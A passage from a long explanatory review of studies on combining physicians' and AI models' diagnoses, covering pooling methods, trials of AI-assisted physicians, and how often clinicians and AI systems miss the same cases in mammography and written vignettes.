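The 3,669 physicians were 2,160 residents, 1,370 attending physicians and 139 fellows. The researchers treated them as one group because the three ranks performed similarly. The models were GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), Gemini Pro 1.0 (Google), Mistral Large (Mistral) and Llama 2 70B (Meta), all released in 2023 or early 2024. Each model received the same text as the physicians and had to name the five most probable diagnoses in order.

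The wording of a request can change a model's answers considerably, so Zöller and colleagues assembled their prompts from optional blocks, including an instruction to act as a medical expert, an instruction to check the diagnoses against the case, and five solved examples. Choosing the best prompt and scoring it on the same cases would have overstated the models' accuracy, so the researchers used cross-validation. They divided the cases into five parts, chose the prompts and set the voting weights on one part, and measured accuracy on the other four. Each part served once as the training set. They ran the procedure ten times and averaged the fifty results.

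Each pool again built its list with the 1/rank rule, but this time each member's points were multiplied by a weight. Every member started with a weight of 1, which grew each time the member got a training case right, by the share of the pool that got the case wrong. In a pool of three, a member who alone was right gained two thirds, two who were right gained a third each, and nobody gained if all three were right. The scheme therefore rewarded members for being right when others were wrong, which accuracy alone does not measure.

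Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had solved only a few cases. As a result, the pool could not weight an excellent physician's answers more heavily than a poor one's. Weighting usually helped, but mixed pools generally outperformed single physicians and single models even when all members had equal weight. For the free-text answers, the researchers reused the SNOMED CT matching from the 2023 study and assigned any wording without an exact match to the closest concept instead of discarding it.

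### What each member added

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The five models together outscored 85% of physicians on the cases each physician had solved, and tied with another 8%. These figures slightly overstate the models' advantage because the models always listed five diagnoses, while a physician could list as few as one, and because a physician who had solved only a few cases may score badly by chance.

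Pooling models with each other helped mainly by reducing the influence of the weak ones. Barabucci, Shia and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*, had tested this with four models on 200 Human Dx cases. Pooling all four gave a top-5 accuracy of 78.0%, which was 19 points above the single-model average of 59.0% but only 6 points above the best model, GPT-4, at 72.0%. Leaving out Llama 2 raised the group's accuracy to 79.0%. Zöller and colleagues' five-model pool likewise beat every single model on top-5 accuracy but only about matched the best one on top-1.

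Adding one physician to any single model, or to the pool of all five models, raised accuracy. The gain was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest, and accuracy kept rising as more physicians joined, up to the maximum of five. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also raised the group's accuracy. So did replacing a physician with the five-model pool, though that counts five models as one member. Even the weakest model, which scored below the average physician, generally made physician groups slightly more accurate.

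These results held in each of the five most common specialties among the cases, including cardiology and infectious diseases. They also held for medical students, who, when pooled with models, outperformed both single physicians and groups of physicians.

A weaker diagnostician can improve a stronger one's list. Suppose a model has a weight of 1.5, a physician has a weight of 1, and the patient has a pulmonary embolism. The model lists pneumonia first and embolism second, and the physician lists embolism first. Embolism gets 0.75 points from the model and 1 from the physician, and its total of 1.75 beats pneumonia's 1.5. If the model had not listed embolism, the physician's one point would have put it second. A lone physician can therefore correct a more heavily weighted model's first choice only if the model listed the right diagnosis further down, but can add a missing diagnosis lower on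 the list.

### How often each side rescued the other

The study also counted how often physicians listed a correct diagnosis that a model had missed, and how often the reverse happened. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list of five in 34% to 54% of cases. Single physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place, and pools of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65%. Single physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. Five-physician pools missed it in 22% of all cases, and the models listed it in 17% to 32% of those.

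These percentages can be used to calculate how often the correct diagnosis appeared on both lists, only one, or neither. The table shows the results for the model that missed the fewest cases and the one that missed the most.

| Pair | Both lists | Model's list only | Physicians' list only | Neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model and one physician | 41% | 25% | 10% | 24% |
| Best model and five physicians | 59% | 7% | 19% | 15% |
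| Worst model and one physician | 31% | 15% | 20% | 34% |
| Worst model and five physicians | 42% | 4% | 36% | 18% |

One physician could add at most 10 percentage points to the best model's coverage, while the model could add up to 25 to the physician's. With five physicians, the model could add at most 7 points to the group's coverage, less than the group could add to the model's. The actual gains are smaller because a merged top five can include only some of the diagnoses on the two lists.

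Physicians and models still missed the same cases more often than expected by chance. If the best model and a single physician had erred independently, both would have missed 17% of cases (0.34 × 0.49) instead of 24%. Their error correlation is about 0.3, and the worst model's is nearly the same. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, attributes the result to systematically different errors that cancel each other out. This is too strong, since even the best model and a physician both missed the correct diagnosis in about a quarter of cases.

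### Different wrong answers

When both diagnosticians in a pair were wrong, two models put the same wrong diagnosis first more often than a physician and a model did. Models also agreed with each other more than with physicians overall, but the difference was particularly large in these cases.

Zöller and colleagues measured this pattern but did not test its cause. One likely reason is that the models learned from much of the same text by similar methods, so a vignette that leads one model to a wrong diagnosis will often mislead the others too. The physicians' mistakes had more varied origins because they came from thousands of people with different training and experience. A physician who has forgotten a disease, or is hurrying through a case on a phone, may give an answer that nobody else would. Some of the diversity in their mistakes may therefore be noise, which lowers a physician's own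 accuracy but harms a pool much less than a mistake that several members repeat.

This also helps explain how one physician could improve a pool of five models. If the models split between the right diagnosis and a popular wrong one, a physician who knows the answer can put the right one ahead, and a physician who doesn't will often add points to a third condition rather than to the popular wrong one.

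### Teaching cases and older models

Human Dx's editors may favor cases with educational value or particular interest for users. Zöller and colleagues think this could have excluded very difficult or rare cases and left too few of the ordinary ones seen in clinics. Physicians' top-1 accuracy on the vignettes was lower than the error rates usually reported in outpatient and emergency care would suggest. The researchers therefore think the improvement is probably an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

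This is convincing for the benefit to physicians, since a pool has few errors to correct when the physician is usually right. It is less clear for the benefit to a model. In a vignette, the physician and the model get the same findings, which someone else has already selected and written down. A physician who has examined the patient may have information that the model lacks, so their errors could overlap less than they did on the vignettes.

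The models probably hadn't seen the cases. Barabucci and colleagues point out that only logged-in users and selected research partners can read the cases, and that contracts barred most of the AI providers from training on the prompts. Human Dx's experts had decided the correct answers before anyone tried to solve the cases.

Eight of the thirteen authors had ties to Human Dx. Two are co-founders with a financial interest in it, three are consultants, and three are former employees. The platform collects physicians' opinions, so it stands to benefit from a finding that those opinions are worth adding to an AI's. One real safeguard is that academic researchers can request the full dataset, though they may use it only to check the results.

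As in the earlier pooling studies, the groups existed only in the calculations. No clinic used a mixed pool's answer to treat a patient, and the researchers did not examine whether better diagnoses would have led to better treatment.

The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone deciding what to do now. The first version of *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024) dates from June 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists results for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. On a test of diagnostic reasoning, o1 scored 97% and physicians scored 74%. Given 76 real emergency cases at triage, it named the exact diagnosis or a near match in 67.1%, against 55.3% for physicians. Models have improved a great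 deal since o1.

Among the five older models, physicians named the correct diagnosis in about 38% of the cases the worst model missed but only about 30% of those the best model missed, which suggests that the cases a better model still misses are harder for people too. If a newer model missed 10% of cases and a physician still named the diagnosis in 30% of those, the physician could help in 3% of all cases, compared with 10% for the best model in the study. The true share might well be lower than 3%.

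### Later pools of people and AI

Two further studies pooled people and AI on yes-or-no questions, and two of the vignette study's authors worked on both. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), one person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI. On six existing datasets, including two on skin cancer, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people.

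Their analysis also shows when such a pool beats both the AI alone and three people voting. The AI has to be more accurate than the people, but not by too much. If the errors are unrelated and each person is right 80% of the time, the AI's accuracy must lie between 80% and the 94.1% calculated earlier. If each person is right only 60% of the time, the range is just 60% to 69%, and a more accurate AI would do best alone. When the people's and the AI's judgements are highly correlated, no such range exists.

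*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of pool with people who saw the AI's answer before deciding. It reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. Four were medical, two on skin lesions and two on spotting lesions during colonoscopy. The pool did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points when they were analysed together.

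People and the AI initially disagreed on about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person wrong. People who received the AI's advice in these cases switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person right. Advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Compared with advice, pooling therefore gained about 8 percentage points from the AI's correct answers and lost about 4 to its errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person shared the AI's mistake more often than not, which is a sign of overlapping errors.

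Where the AI alone was more accurate than people who received advice, pooling narrowed the gap. Both studies support keeping judgements separate, but they do not replicate the vignette study, because neither asked for open-ended diagnoses.

More discouraging evidence comes from outside medicine. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that combining people's answers with an AI's raised accuracy to only 69.3%, from 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so choosing perfectly between them would have gained 8.9 points instead of 0.4. The researchers tried to find those items by looking for low AI confidence, but the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In the experiment with distorted photographs by Steyvers and colleagues, however, confidence had helped greatly in deciding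 whom to believe.

### Whether physicians hold back a stronger AI

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that physicians may soon do more harm than good when they work with AI. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that AI alone will outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis. They expect that once AI is consistently better, physicians who try to correct its errors will make its performance worse.

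Three randomised trials listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* fit this prediction. Each compared physicians alone, physicians with access to an AI, and the AI alone. Goh and colleagues ran two of them, in 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4. McDuff and colleagues ran the third, in 2025, with a Google model on difficult published cases.

| Study | Measure | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
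|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning score, 6 vignettes | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management reasoning score, 5 vignettes | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Top-10 accuracy, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Physicians with AI scored higher than physicians without it in each study, but lower than the AI alone. The gap between the AI alone and physicians using it was 16 percentage points in the first study and less than one in the second, which is too small to be evidence that adding physicians did harm. *RareLens* (2026) reports a large gap for a more recent system for rare diseases. The AI alone succeeded at every step of a case 21.3% of the time, physicians using it 10.0%, and unaided physicians 0.8%.

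The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises its results in standard deviations. On average, combinations scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. They scored 0.46 above the human when the human was better, and 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better. The experiments differed in many other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that the AI's better performance caused the loss. Only a minority of the experiments were medical.

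*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health care studies. In those studies, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

In all three trials in the table, physicians with access to the AI could see its answers and reject them. This is risky when the AI is much more accurate than the physician. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 cases and a physician on 750, and the physician is right on 15 of the AI's 50 errors, which is the 30% rescue rate of the best model in the vignette study. The physician is then wrong on 215 cases that the AI gets right. If the physician overruled the AI only on the 15 cases where the physician is right and the AI is wrong, accuracy would rise from 95% to 96.5%. Wrongly overruling the AI on 15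 of the other 215 cases as well would cancel that gain.

A pool avoids this risk if it weights its members correctly. On a yes-or-no question, an AI with a much larger weight always outvotes a single physician, whose answer then has no effect. On an open-ended case, the physician can still add a diagnosis for consideration. But a pool that gives everyone an equal vote can hold back a strong AI, just as an overconfident physician can. The three trials are therefore good evidence against giving a weaker physician an unrestricted right to overrule the AI, but they don't show that the physician's separate answer is useless. Zöller and colleagues' study does test whether that answer helps, though with models that missed at least a third of the diagnoses.

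*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) connects the dispute to overlapping information. It models people who combine an AI's advice with their own evidence but neglect the overlap, in effect counting the same evidence twice. Complementarity is then possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help people before it becomes good enough to replace them. As the overlap grows, the AI has to be more capable to help people but can be less capable and still do better without them, so the range of AI ability in which the two should work together shrinks.

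People may also be able to learn when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and finds that most gave participants little chance to learn this, for example by not telling them which answers had been right. People and AI together did somewhat better in studies that gave such feedback. When the AI explained its answers, the combination tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone if people also received feedback, but to do worse than the better of the two if they didn't. The paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly, since the studies may have differed in other ways.

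Some recent results are inconclusive. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, found no significant difference between physicians with AI help and the AI alone. The assisted physicians' odds of success were 1.24 times the AI's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the physicians could have been considerably worse or better.

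It also matters whether the AI joins one physician or several. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, a model working from written radiology reports named the first diagnosis more accurately than individual readers did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers combined the readers' answers. An AI that is more accurate than most physicians can therefore still be close in accuracy to a group of them. The vignette study likewise found that five physicians could supply far more of the diagnoses a model missed than one physician could.

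Both sides of the dispute have financial interests. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Neal Khosla, a co-author of the JAMA essay, runs the health company Curai Health, and that another co-author, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found physicians matching or beating AI, for instance on cases with unusual features. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay involved, and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His argument about chest pain concerns what patients will accept and doesn't settle the question of accuracy.

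The physician Sumant Ranji points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that many of the studies cited as evidence that AI can outperform physicians score separate steps of care, such as taking a history or naming a diagnosis, and that doing better on those steps does not always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model that supported clinicians improved their documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often as without it. The trial did not test an AI working alone or a pool, so it can't show which arrangement is best, but it does show that a higher score for any arrangement would not be enough to establish a benefit to patients.

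## How often AI and clinicians fail on the same cases

To find out how often a clinician and an AI fail together, researchers have to record both answers to every case, score them against the same reference standard, and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the AI wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong. Few studies publish all four counts. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies of AI reading screening mammograms, covering 447,676 examinations. They could tabulate the AI's missed cancers and false alarms, but these totals don't show how many of the errors radiologists also made.

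### A worked four-cell table

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the four counts. The researchers ran a commercial AI program on the mammograms of 454 women who had already had cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other (contralateral breast cancer). The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a cancer as detected by the program if the score was above 10 and the program had marked the right place. For the radiologists, they used the reports written at the time of the mammograms.

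| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

The simplest measure of overlap is the shared-error rate, the share of cases that both the AI and the clinicians get wrong. Here it is 145 of 454 cancers, or 32%. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) call this the "double-fault rate", a term from engineering. The rate depends heavily on how hard the cases are, so it needs to be compared with the rate expected if the misses were unrelated. The AI missed 40.3% of the cancers and the radiologists missed 46.5%, so if their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed 18.7%, or about 85 cancers. The actual number, 145, is 1.7 times as high.

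The error correlation from the earlier sections is what statisticians call the phi coefficient. It can be read straight off the table:

(205 × 145 − 66 × 38) / √(271 × 183 × 243 × 211) = 0.54

Cohen's kappa instead compares how often the two agree with how often they would agree by chance. The AI and the radiologists were both right or both wrong on 77.1% of the cancers, compared with the 50.7% expected if their misses were unrelated. Kappa divides this excess agreement by the largest excess possible, (77.1 − 50.7) / (100 − 50.7), which also gives 0.54. Phi and kappa are identical when both parties have the same error rate, and close when the rates are similar.

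The AI, the radiologists or both found 309 of the cancers (68%). If their misses had been unrelated, the figure would have been 81%. Without the AI, the radiologists found 53.5%, so the overlap in misses reduced the most the AI could add from about 28 percentage points to 14.5.

The study's design probably increased the overlap. Many of these women also had ultrasound scans. When ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging revealed a cancer that the mammogram did not show, the researchers used the latest mammogram from the preceding 12 months. Some of the 145 shared misses may therefore be mammograms that showed no sign of cancer.

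The AI also gave lower scores to the cancers that only it found, with a median of 33, compared with 81 for the cancers that the radiologists found too. If a hospital raised the threshold above 10 to reduce false alarms, the AI would miss a larger share of the cancers that only it had found than of the shared ones.

### Misses overlap more than false alarms

A sample made up entirely of cancers can show shared misses but not shared false alarms. Jung and colleagues also ran the program on mammograms from 454 women of similar age and breast density whose cancer had not come back. It flagged 28 of them. The radiologists had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as negative and asked for more imaging in the other three. Without knowing how many of the other 426 women the radiologists flagged, we can't build a second four-cell table or tell whether three shared false alarms are more than chance would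 produce.

Even so, the contrast is large. The radiologists had also missed 79% of the cancers that the AI missed, but had shared only 11% of its false alarms. This affects the choice of pooling rule. If a clinic investigates whenever either the radiologist or the AI flags a mammogram, detection in this sample rises from 53.5% to 68%, and the 25 false alarms raised only by the AI add 5.5% of the healthy women to the list for further tests. If it investigates only when both flag the mammogram, it avoids those 25 false alarms, but detection falls to 45%.

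### What counts as a miss

Australia's breast screening program has two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, asked whether an AI could find cancers that both had missed. They started with 729 cancers in women whose previous mammogram both readers had passed as normal. Experienced radiologists reviewed those earlier images and classed about a quarter of the cancers as missed, meaning that they were visible but nobody had acted on them.

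Two research models, which the team had adapted to Australian images, found 83.0% and 79.8% of the cancers that two screening readers had missed. They found 89.5% and 87.3% of the other cancers. Each model's miss rate was therefore about 1.6 times as high on the cancers that the readers had missed. The models also did worse on cancers that two experts had outlined differently, so cancers that are hard for a radiologist to locate tend to be hard for the AI as well.

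This overlap is much smaller than in the contralateral study. There the AI missed 69% of the cancers that the radiologists missed, more than four times the 16% it missed among those they found. The studies used different AI models and images, but their different definitions of a miss probably explain much of the gap. Jiang and colleagues excluded from their "missed" group any cancers that experts could not see even in hindsight, whereas Jung and colleagues counted every cancer that the radiologists had not reported.

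Interval cancers, which are found between a normal screening result and the next screening appointment, show the same problem in a more extreme form. In a Spanish study that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, the AI missed none of the 98 cancers found at screening but 13 of the 15 interval cancers. Those counts give a phi of 0.92, which would mean that the AI and the radiologists miss almost the same cancers. But an interval cancer may have grown after the screening, in which case neither the AI nor the radiologists could have found it then. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the normal three-dimensional mammograms that preceded 46 interval cancers. They judged only eight of the cancers to be clear misses, and in 19 cases they still saw nothing suspicious.

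The AI gave 27 of the same 46 cases a raised risk score, but in 11 of those it marked the wrong place. It caught 59% of the cancers that screening had missed if a raised score is enough, but only 35% if the location must also be correct. A wrong mark may still prompt a second look that finds the tumor, but it may equally send the radiologist to healthy tissue.

### Cancers that only one side missed

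A hybrid pool can gain only from cases in the two middle cells of the table, where only one party is wrong. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) compared 26 such cancers. The AI, the same commercial product as in the contralateral study, missed 15 of them, and human readers missed the other 11. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the human readers missed. The human-missed cancers also showed more calcium deposits and looked more suspicious in hindsight, but with so few cases those differences could be due to chance.

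Several radiologists read each mammogram, and a cancer counted as missed by humans if even one of them missed it. Some of the larger tumors may therefore have been counted as missed because of an ordinary lapse that most colleagues would have caught. Because the researchers selected cases where the AI and the readers disagreed, the study can't be used to estimate how often both missed the same cancer.

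A second small study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, also found that the cancers the AI missed were smaller on average than those the readers missed. Of 95 cancers found at screening, at least one first reader missed 15, with an average size of 16.2 mm, and the AI missed eight, with an average size of 10.4 mm. Size doesn't fully explain the AI's misses, though. In a Swedish study in Zeng and colleagues' review, three of the seven cancers that an AI missed measured 7 mm or less, but three others measured 20 mm.

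Tumor type and earlier surgery may also affect whether the AI or the radiologists find a cancer. Eight of the 66 contralateral cancers that only the AI found were invasive lobular carcinomas, which often form no distinct lump, compared with one of the 38 that only the radiologists found. Radiologists did relatively better in women whose first cancer had been treated by removing only part of the breast. These women accounted for 68% of the cancers that only the radiologists found and 41% of those that only the AI found.

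### Written cases

There is less evidence on language models and physicians, and it comes from vignettes and simulated patients. Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-cell table for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases, so they want each hospital to run its own audit.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a medical AI system, and four general models: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3. Most of the researchers work for Doctorina's developer. Each system questioned a simulated patient in Polish in 150 invented primary care cases and then named a diagnosis. Eight physicians did the same for 30 cases each, so every case had answers from one or two physicians. Doctorina's first diagnosis was right in 82.0% of cases, the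 other systems' in 66.7% to 78.7%, and the physicians' in 57.0%.

All five AI systems were wrong on eight cases. Given their accuracies, the expected number would be about 0.15 if their errors were unrelated. On seven of the eight, every physician who had seen the case was also wrong. Physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall, so if their errors had been unrelated to those of the AI systems, this would be expected on at most three or four of the eight. Adding a physician to the AI systems would therefore have helped little on these cases.

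Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and some of the apparent shared errors may come from flaws in the reference standard. Three clinicians agreed on the reference diagnosis for each case. If that diagnosis was doubtful, everyone who gave a reasonable answer would count as wrong. Nkansah and colleagues list ambiguous references among the things to check in these cases, along with unusual presentations and questions that nobody asked.

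*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* gives a more complete breakdown for 40 cases. A group of physicians counted as right if more than half of its members were right. The results below are for senior physicians and Claude Sonnet 4.5, before anyone had seen the AI's answers.

| | Senior physicians right | Senior physicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 23 | 13 |
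| Model wrong | 0 | 4 |

Judged by majority, the senior physicians were wrong on all four cases the model missed, while the model was right on 13 of the 17 cases they missed. Individual physicians may have done better than this suggests, because a majority count hides a lone correct answer. In the much larger study by Zöller and colleagues, individual physicians could supply about a third of the diagnoses that older, weaker models missed.

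### Whether a second AI is a second opinion

A hospital that already uses one AI could add another instead of a clinician. By Nkansah and colleagues' counts, Doctorina was wrong on 27 of the 150 cases. Kimi K3 was right on 12 of those and Claude Opus 5 on 11, so either could in principle have corrected over 40% of Doctorina's errors. The difficulty is knowing when to believe the second system. Kimi was wrong on 17 cases that Doctorina got right, so always switching to Kimi's answer would have lowered accuracy.

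Kappa for right and wrong answers was 0.39 between Doctorina and Kimi, and 0.35 between Doctorina and Opus. When the researchers ran Doctorina twice on the same cases, kappa between the two runs was 0.52, well short of perfect agreement at 1. The runs differed because language models produce their answers partly at random and the simulated patient's replies also varied. Compared with 0.52, a kappa of 0.39 with a different company's model is substantial overlap.

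AI systems also failed together on harder cases. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real cases, most of them orthopedic and nearly all with X-rays or other images. They chose each case for a feature they expected to mislead the systems. No system passed more than eight cases, and all seven failed the same 11. Failure was so common that, given the systems' individual pass rates, all seven would be expected to fail about six of the same cases even if their errors were unrelated. One patient also appears twice among the 11, because the researchers used some cases in two question formats.

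In ClinEdge, most of the AI systems chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, and all seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. A doctor who consulted a second system would often have got the same wrong answer, stated just as confidently. ClinEdge included no physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether they would have made the same mistakes.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four groups of three models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions. Giving every model the same passages from a radiology reference site did not lower this rate, which was 6.5% with the passages. Voting left the groups slightly less accurate than their best member.

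The largest comparisons of models come from outside medicine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used exam-style questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is the figure Kohli cites. Random picks would have agreed 33% of the time. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

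As in Kohli's panel, choosing a different supplier made little difference. On the 71-model leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered far more. By the study's estimates, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

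*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with another measure. Kappa on right and wrong answers counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they chose different options. The paper's measure instead compares which options the models chose and the probabilities they assigned to them, then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models made more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups.

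Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models on judging which of two responses was better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller one with freely downloadable weights. The weaker models' errors were therefore more independent of the leading models' errors, but adding weaker models did not always improve the majority vote because they were also wrong more often.

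Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all members of a panel fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while a calculation based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, but a vote, or any other rule that selects one of the models' answers, cannot be right on any of them. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all of the models tested failed on the same 12.7%. Diagnosis is also open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may make panels of models look safer than they would be in a clinic.

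### Comparing overlap across tasks

Most of the figures in this table follow from the published counts. "Chance" means the rate of shared errors expected if errors were unrelated.

| Pair | Both wrong | Ratio to chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists and AI, contralateral breast cancers | 32% | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| One physician and the best older model, vignettes | 24% | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Senior physicians and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rare orthopedic diseases | 10% | 2.4 | 0.26 |
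| Doctorina and Kimi K3, simulated consultations | 10% | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| Doctorina and Claude Opus 5, simulated consultations | 11% | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| Two runs of Doctorina, simulated consultations | 11% | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Average pair of systems, ClinEdge | 66% | 1.1 | 0.23 |

The share of cases that both get wrong mainly reflects how difficult the cases are, so it is useful within one hospital but not for comparing studies. The ratio of that share to the share expected by chance is also limited, because it cannot exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two error rates. The ClinEdge systems failed on about 79% of cases, so their ratio could not have been much above 1.3, and a ratio of 1.1 does not show that their errors were independent. For two diagnosticians who are each wrong on 5% of cases, the ratio could be as high as 20.

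Kappa and phi account for error rates and are the best of these measures for comparing studies, but neither can reach 1 when one party is much more accurate than the other. In the orthopedic study, the senior physicians shared all of the model's errors, the most overlap the error rates allowed, yet kappa was only 0.26 and phi 0.39. A low value can therefore mean that the two parties make different errors or that one makes far fewer.

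Both measures also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose a clinician and an AI are each wrong on half of 40 hard cases, and their errors are unrelated, so both are wrong on 10 and kappa is zero. Adding 60 easy cases that both get right raises kappa to 0.38, even though neither has changed, because all their errors now fall within the same 40 of the 100 cases. This may be one reason why ClinEdge, which has almost no easy cases, has the lowest kappa in the table even though its systems often made identical mistakes.

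Figures for the same wrong answer also need adjusting for the number of options. Kim and colleagues' 60% is 1.8 times its chance level and their 42% is 3.3 times, which makes the second leaderboard look worse. Dividing the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, as kappa does, gives 0.40 and 0.34, which makes the first look worse. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both kinds of overlap in one number. It takes the cases that at least one of two models gets wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For the contralateral cancers, the figure would be 145 of 249, or 58%.

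With those cautions, overlap looks greatest in mammography, at least in samples that include cancers barely visible on the image. On written cases, kappa is around 0.3 between physicians and models and a little under 0.4 between two strong models. This would fit with a physician being a more independent partner than a second AI, but the two figures come from different cases, models and scoring methods, any of which could easily explain the gap. No study has yet tested today's models and a large number of physicians on the same cases and published how often each pair failed together.

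## Why AI and clinicians make the same mistakes

A clinician and an AI can both misdiagnose a patient even when neither has seen the other's answer. The illness may be hard for anyone to recognise, or the record they both rely on may be misleading. The AI may also have learned the mistake from clinicians. These causes need different remedies. For example, a fuller record won't help an AI that learned from wrong diagnoses.

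### Cases that are hard for everyone

Software engineers studied shared errors decades ago. One way to make critical software safer is to have several people write the same program separately and combine the programs' outputs by vote. This works best if the programs fail independently, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986. Amoei and colleagues recount that Knight and Leveson ran each of 27 separately written programs through a million tests and found that the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

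A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had published a model that explains how this can happen. Every input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program will fail on it. Two programs fail independently on any one input, but both are more likely to fail on difficult inputs, so their failures are correlated across all inputs.

The same reasoning applies to diagnosis. Suppose 20% of cases are hard, and that a clinician and an AI are each wrong on 50% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones.

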